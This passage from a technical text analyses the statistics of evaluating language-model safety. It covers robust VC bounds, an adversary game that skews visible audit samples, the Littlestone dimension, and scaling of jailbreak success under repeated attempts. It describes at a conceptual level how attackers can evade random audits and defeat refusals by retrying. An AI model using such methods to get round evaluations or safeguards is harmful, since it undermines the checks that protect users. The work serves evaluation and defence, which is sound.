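The construction needs 2^(m − 1) altered versions of each prompt, so the robust VC dimension grows only with the logarithm of the number of versions. Similarly, for any class, if each prompt has at most k versions, the robust VC dimension is at most of order d log k. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2025) cite this result, by Attias and others in 2022, in *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance*. Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour (2018) had earlier proved, in *Improved Generalization Bounds for Robust Learning*, that a number of prompts of order dk log k is enough for a fixed accuracy, even for random mixtures of models from H.

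*Robust Empirical Risk Minimization with Tolerance* (2022) derives a slightly weaker bound with a short counting argument. A suite of m prompts has at most km versions in total, and a model's ordinary results on all of them determine its robust results. The number of robust patterns is therefore at most Π(km), which the Sauer–Shelah lemma limits to (ekm/d)^d. A class can produce all 2^m robust patterns only if 2^m ≤ (ekm/d)^d. The table applies this bound to d = 10 and uses the Vapnik–Chervonenkis inequality with ε = δ = 0.05 to calculate the number of prompts. The last column gives the number of responses needed to test one model on every version.

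| Versions of each prompt, k | Robust VC dimension at most | Prompts | Responses per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no attacker) | 10 | 408,000 | 408,000 |
| 100 | 116 | 566,000 | 56.6 million |
| 1,000 | 153 | 644,000 | 644 million |
| 1,000,000 | 260 | 874,000 | 874 billion |

Going from one version of each prompt to a million roughly doubles the number of prompts but multiplies the number of responses by about two million. Searching for failing versions is therefore a much greater obstacle than sampling the extra prompts.

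For a finite class, the attacker does not increase the number of prompts needed, because N models still produce at most N patterns of passes and failures. If a developer chooses among 1,000 versions of a model that were finished before the prompts were drawn, 2,120 prompts are still enough to estimate every version's robust pass rate to within 0.05, provided the evaluator can find the worst form of each prompt.

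All these results require the evaluator to specify U(x) in advance. Ashtiani and colleagues consider this a major drawback of the theory, because nobody can realistically know which alterations attackers will use. A model that passes every prompt in 20 languages may still comply when an attacker writes the same requests in a cipher.

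## Attackers who adapt to the evaluation

The bounds for altered prompts assume that the attacker's choices don't depend on the evaluation. But if a company checks a random sample of its live traffic and suspends accounts when it finds misuse, users learn something about which prompts it checked and can choose their next prompts accordingly. Learning theory shows exactly when random checks remain reliable against users who adapt in this way. It gives much weaker guarantees against attackers who never see the evaluation and keep trying prompts until one works.

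### A sampling game

*The Adversarial Robustness of Sampling* (Ben-Eliezer and Yogev, 2019) describes random checks as a game between an adversary and a sampler, here called the auditor. In each of n rounds, the adversary sends a prompt and the auditor decides whether to add it to a sample. The adversary sees the decision before choosing the next prompt. The adversary wins if, for at least one model in H, the pass rate on the final sample differs by more than ε from the pass rate on all n prompts.

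In this game, the auditor wants to know the pass rate on the prompts that users really sent, and relies only on the randomness in choosing which prompts to check. The game involves no distribution D. If the adversary had to write down all n prompts in advance, a random sample of order (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² would be enough, as it is for prompts drawn from D.

The adversary need not be malicious. Woodruff and Zhou (2026) point out in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* that ordinary users also react to what a system does, which can make later inputs depend on its earlier random choices.

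### Eight rounds against length cutoffs

Let H be the class of length cutoffs for prompts of 1 to 255 tokens. The adversary keeps track of a range of lengths and always sends a prompt of the middle length. If the auditor samples the prompt, the adversary continues with the longer half of the range. Otherwise, it continues with the shorter half. One game might go as follows.

| Round | Lengths still in play | Length sent | Sampled? |
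|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–255 | 128 | no |
| 2 | 1–127 | 64 | yes |
| 3 | 65–127 | 96 | no |
| 4 | 65–95 | 80 | no |
| 5 | 65–79 | 72 | yes |
| 6 | 73–79 | 76 | no |
| 7 | 73–75 | 74 | no |
| 8 | 73 | 73 | yes |

The sampled prompts have 64, 72 and 73 tokens, and all the others are longer. The sampled prompts are the shortest whichever prompts the auditor samples, because each new prompt is longer than every earlier sampled prompt and shorter than every earlier unsampled one. A model that passes prompts of up to 73 tokens and fails longer ones has a measured pass rate of 100 percent, although it passes only three of the eight prompts.

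If lengths could be any real number, the adversary could continue for any number of rounds. If an auditor sampled 1 percent of the traffic, some cutoff model would pass every sampled prompt but only about 1 percent of all prompts. With a 10 percent sample, the gap between the two pass rates would be about 90 points. Uniform convergence therefore fails even though the class has VC dimension 1.

Because real lengths are whole numbers, this attack ends after 13 rounds when lengths go up to 8,191 tokens. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev prove that a refined version defeats samples that are too small, but for n rounds their theorem requires at least n^(6 ln n) different cutoffs, which is about 10⁴⁹⁷ for a million rounds. There are more possible texts than that, but cutoffs in a list of texts sorted alphabetically, for example, would poorly describe how language models fail.

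### Why one finished model is not at risk

The adversary can't choose where the bisection ends, because this depends on the auditor's random choices. The game above gives a misleading result for a cutoff of 73 tokens, but at the start nobody could have known that it would be 73. For a model that was complete before the game began, Ben-Eliezer and Yogev prove that a random sample of

k = 2 ln(2/δ) / ε²

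prompts is enough, whatever the adversary does. With ε = δ = 0.05 this is 2,952 prompts, four times the 738 needed for independent draws from D. The formula is for reservoir sampling, which keeps a sample of fixed size. The first k prompts enter the sample, and after that the i-th prompt replaces a random member of it with probability k/i.

The reason is easiest to see if the auditor samples each prompt independently with probability q. We can keep a running score that changes only when the model fails a prompt, rising by 1 − q if the auditor samples that prompt and falling by q if not. The average change is zero whatever prompt the adversary sends, because the auditor chooses at random after the prompt is sent. Such a sequence of scores is called a martingale, and inequalities like Hoeffding's hold for it even though the prompts are not independent. The final score is the number of failures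 in the sample minus q times the number in the whole stream, so a small score means that the two failure rates are close.

For N models fixed in advance, the auditor can again allow each a failure probability of δ/N. Testing 1,000 models then requires 8,478 prompts, compared with 2,120 when prompts are drawn from D. The danger arises when a developer uses the sampled prompts to choose or train a model from a much larger class.

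Keeping the sample secret also defeats the attack. If users can't tell which prompts the auditor sampled, their prompts can't depend on the sample, and the VC dimension again determines the sample size. For cutoffs among 8,192 possible lengths, Massart's inequality shows that 738 prompts drawn at random from the log are enough, whereas the finite-class formula for a visible sample gives 10,160. For cases where some information must be released, Woodruff and Zhou describe methods that use differential privacy to hide the random choices.

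### The Littlestone dimension

The bisection is an example of a mistake tree, which has a prompt at the top, with one branch for a pass and one for a fail. Each branch leads to another prompt with two branches, and so on for a fixed number of levels. H shatters the tree if, for every path from top to bottom, some model in H produces the results along that path. The Littlestone dimension, ℓ, is the number of levels in the deepest tree that H shatters, or infinity if there is no deepest one.

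For prompts of 1 to 255 tokens, the tree starts at 128 and continues at 192 after a pass or 64 after a fail. It has eight levels and 256 paths, one for each possible cutoff. In general, a class of c cutoffs has a Littlestone dimension of log₂ c, rounded down, as Daga and Ramu (2026) note in *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?*

An adversary can turn any shattered tree into an attack by taking the pass branch when the auditor samples a prompt and the fail branch otherwise. After ℓ rounds, H contains a model that passes every sampled prompt and fails all the others. The auditor can keep the gap within ε only by sampling at least a fraction 1 − ε of these ℓ prompts. If ℓ is infinite, the attack works for a stream of any length.

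In a shattered tree, unlike a shattered set, the next prompt may depend on earlier results. A shattered set of d prompts also gives a shattered tree, with the same prompt repeated across each level, so the Littlestone dimension ℓ is at least d. A tree with ℓ levels has 2^ℓ paths, and a different model fits each path, so a class of N models has ℓ ≤ log₂ N. *Inapproximability of VC Dimension and Littlestone's Dimension* (2017) states both inequalities.

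Nick Littlestone introduced the dimension in the 1980s to study prediction. Suppose someone guesses whether a model will pass each prompt, learns the result after each guess, and knows only that the model belongs to H. The best method makes at most ℓ mistakes on any sequence of prompts, and no deterministic method can guarantee fewer. For length cutoffs, the best method is binary search.

The exact Littlestone dimension is known for few classes. Daga and Ramu calculated it for models that fail on a single run of consecutive prompts, and checked their formulas with the proof assistant Lean. For 8,192 prompts, the class has VC dimension 2 and Littlestone dimension 24, just below the limit of 25 set by its size. The obvious strategy is to wait for the first failure and then use binary search to locate both ends of the run. For some numbers of prompts, an adversary can cause one more mistake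 than necessary under this strategy.

| Class | VC dimension | Littlestone dimension |
|---|---|---|
| All models that fail at most 10 prompts | 10 | 10 |
| Cutoffs among 8,192 lengths | 1 | 13 |
| One run of failures among 8,192 lengths | 2 | 24 |
| Cutoffs at any real number | 1 | infinite |
| Half-spaces over n real-valued features | n + 1 | infinite |

In the first row, someone who always guesses "pass" makes at most ten mistakes, even if there are infinitely many prompts. The infinite values in the last two rows have a common cause. Shelah proved in 1978 that a class has infinite Littlestone dimension exactly when it contains arbitrarily long sequences of cutoffs (Alon, Beimel and colleagues, 2020, *Closure Properties for Private Classification and Online Prediction*). That is, for every k, some k prompts can be ordered so that, for each position, a model in the class separates the prompts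 before it from those after it. Length cutoffs are the standard example of a class with this property.

### A law of large numbers for adaptive prompts

Alon and colleagues proved in 2021 that random checks can be reliable for every model in H at once exactly when ℓ is finite. In that case, a sample of order

(ℓ + ln(1/δ)) / ε²

is enough against any adversary, however long the stream is. This is the sharp rate for independent prompts with ℓ in place of d. The theorem does not give the constant. If ℓ is infinite, no method of sampling can give this guarantee with a sample size that stays fixed as the stream grows.

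The original proof for independent prompts doesn't work here because it counts the pass/fail patterns on a fixed set of 2m prompts. In the game, the prompts depend on the auditor's random choices, so there is no fixed set. Alon and colleagues instead count rules that give each prompt a verdict as it arrives, using a construction that Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz published in 2009.

Each rule consists of the best prediction method and a list of at most ℓ rounds in which to reverse its guess. For any model in H, the method makes at most ℓ mistakes, so the rule that reverses exactly those guesses reproduces the model's results. For a stream of n prompts, the number of possible lists is

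C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, ℓ),

the same sum as in the Sauer–Shelah lemma. A rule gives its verdict on a prompt before the auditor decides whether to sample it, so the argument for one finished model applies to every rule.

As before, imagining a second sample reduces the problem to one about twice as many prompts as the auditor sampled. Summing the probabilities of error over all rules then gives a bound with an extra logarithm, which Alon and colleagues removed with a new form of chaining.

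*Robust Streaming, Sampling, and a Perspective on Online Learning* (Dogariu and Yu, 2023) draws a parallel between statistical and online learning. A class with finite VC dimension can be learned from random examples, and random samples represent it well. If the class also has finite Littlestone dimension, the same is true when an adversary chooses the examples one at a time.

For real networks, the Littlestone dimension ℓ is finite, so the guarantee exists. The 16-bit limit on d for a model with 8 billion weights also applies to ℓ, so ℓ is at most 1.28 × 10¹¹. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev's formula for finite classes then gives about 7.1 × 10¹³ prompts for ε = δ = 0.05. A service that received a billion prompts a day and kept them all would need 194 years to collect that many, so the guarantee is vacuous for any realistic sample. Adaptive prompts are only a small part of the reason, since the corresponding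 formula for independent prompts already gives 1.8 × 10¹³.

### Auditing live traffic

The game describes an auditor who checks a random part of live traffic. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev give a similar example from databases, where a system assigns each incoming query at random to one of K servers, so each server receives a random sample of all queries. Their theorem shows that a large enough sample stays representative even if someone tries to skew it.

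For a single deployed model, such an audit needs weaker assumptions than a suite does. Nobody has to specify D, and users can send related prompts or react to earlier responses. With 2,952 randomly chosen prompts, the auditor can estimate the share of failures in the traffic to within 0.05 at 95 percent confidence. But the auditor must select prompts at random, after users have sent them. Neither conversations flagged by a filter nor prompts that broke an earlier model represent the whole traffic.

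The result applies only to traffic that has already arrived. Attackers may send different prompts the next day, so the audit would have to continue. Reservoir sampling can keep the sample representative at every moment. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev prove that this requires only a slightly larger sample, with an extra term that grows like ln ln n, which is about 3 for a billion prompts.

Like a suite, an audit can miss rare but serious failures. If ten out of ten million responses contain dangerous instructions, a random sample of 2,952 has only about a 0.3 percent chance of including any of them.

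### The worst prompt

When evaluators fix a suite before release, attackers write their prompts after the evaluation, and those prompts need not resemble any in the suite. An attacker who wants one harmful answer needs only one prompt that works. The risk therefore depends on the highest failure probability of any prompt the attacker could send, and a true pass rate places almost no limit on that probability.

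Let f(x) be the probability that the model fails prompt x. If the failure rate under D is at most ε, then

f(x) ≤ ε / D(x),

because prompt x alone contributes D(x)f(x) to the average. This limits f(x) only if D(x) is larger than ε. After a clean result on 520 random prompts, ε is 0.57 percent, and hardly any single prompt is that common. A prompt that makes up one in a million of D could fail every time and add only 0.0001 percentage points to the failure rate.

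If the failures are scattered at random, as in Srivastava's construction, an attacker who can only send prompts and read the answers is no better at finding them than an evaluator with the same number of attempts. But an attacker has to find only one failure, while the evaluator has to rule out all of them. There may also be many attackers, who can share what works and together make more attempts than the evaluator could make.

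### Repeated attempts

Because responses are partly random, an attacker can also repeat a request that the model has refused. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 1/174, the upper limit after no failures on 520 prompts, an attacker has a 5.6 percent chance of at least one success in 10 attempts, 44 percent in 100, and 99.7 percent in 1,000.

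This calculation uses the same p for every request. In practice, some requests are much more likely to succeed than others, which changes the curve. The table shows three sets of requests, each with an average success rate of 1 percent per attempt. In the middle column, p follows a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1, with α = 0.3 and β = 29.7.

| Attempts per request | p = 1% for every request | p varies (beta distribution) | p = 10% for a tenth of requests, 0 for the rest |
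|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 8.4% | 6.5% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 35.9% | 10.0% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 65.6% | 10.0% |

A suite that tests each request once gives the same expected pass rate in all three cases. When the average p stays the same, variation in p always lowers the curve, because attackers waste further attempts on requests that have already succeeded, and the remaining requests are harder than average.

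*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, January 2026) fits a beta distribution to the successes in 100 attempts per request and uses it to predict the share of requests that succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts. Under this distribution, the share of requests that have not yet succeeded after k attempts falls roughly like k^(−α), because the remaining requests are mostly those whose chance of success per attempt is below about 1/k, and the share of such requests shrinks at that rate. If 40 percent have not succeeded after 100 attempts and α is 0.3, about 20 percent will remain after 1,000.

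Feng and colleagues tested the method on 159 harmful requests, with three attack methods, two older models and two judges. Over the twelve combinations, the predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. A simpler method, which puts each request's observed success rate into the formula for repeated attempts, was off by 12.04 points. It treats a request with no successes in 100 attempts as if it could never succeed. But a request with a 0.5 percent chance of success per attempt has no successes in 100 attempts about 61 percent of the time, and at least one of 1,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed.

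The most dangerous attack can also depend on the number of attempts, so a pass rate based on single attempts can be a poor guide to which attacks matter most. Against OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, one method had a lower success rate than another on the first attempt but a higher one after 15.

### Polynomial and exponential curves

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, published in June, describe two forms of the curve. After k attempts, the share of requests that have not yet succeeded is roughly

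C k^(−ν) e^(−μk),

where C, ν and μ depend on the model, the attack and the requests. If μ is zero, the share falls polynomially, as in Feng and colleagues' analysis. If μ is positive, it eventually falls exponentially. On a small Llama model, repeated attempts succeeded much faster when the attacker added text crafted to overcome refusals than when the attacker sent the same requests unchanged. On a stronger OpenAI model, the curve stayed polynomial even with such text.

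The value of μ depends on the requests that the model handles most safely. If some requests have a success probability arbitrarily close to zero, a few of them will still not have succeeded after a very large number of attempts, and μ is zero. If every request has at least a 1 percent chance of success on each attempt, the share that has not succeeded after k attempts is at most 0.99^k. This contrast is unrelated to whether the growth function is polynomial or exponential. The growth function concerns the number of pass/fail patterns that a class can produce, while the curve here is for a single model and depends on the number of attempts.

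Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes both accounts. In tests on five open models with 3 to 9 billion weights, the data did not follow a fixed power of k, because the exponent drifted as attempts increased. Biroli also argues that the exponential part may be a side effect of using a limited set of requests. If a set contains 400 requests and the hardest has a success probability of 0.1 percent, the share of requests that have not yet succeeded must eventually fall like 0.999^k. A larger set would probably include harder requests and postpone this stage. The predictions of Biroli's own five-parameter model, made from at most 100 altered versions of each request, held up for 10,000.

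All three analyses assume that attempts at the same request are independent, so they don't cover attackers who use each refusal to improve the next attempt. Feng and colleagues also warn that their fitted values may change with a different set of requests. A curve fitted to the requests in a suite can show how quickly those requests would succeed under repeated attempts, but it can't put an upper bound on the success probability of a request that an attacker has yet to think of.
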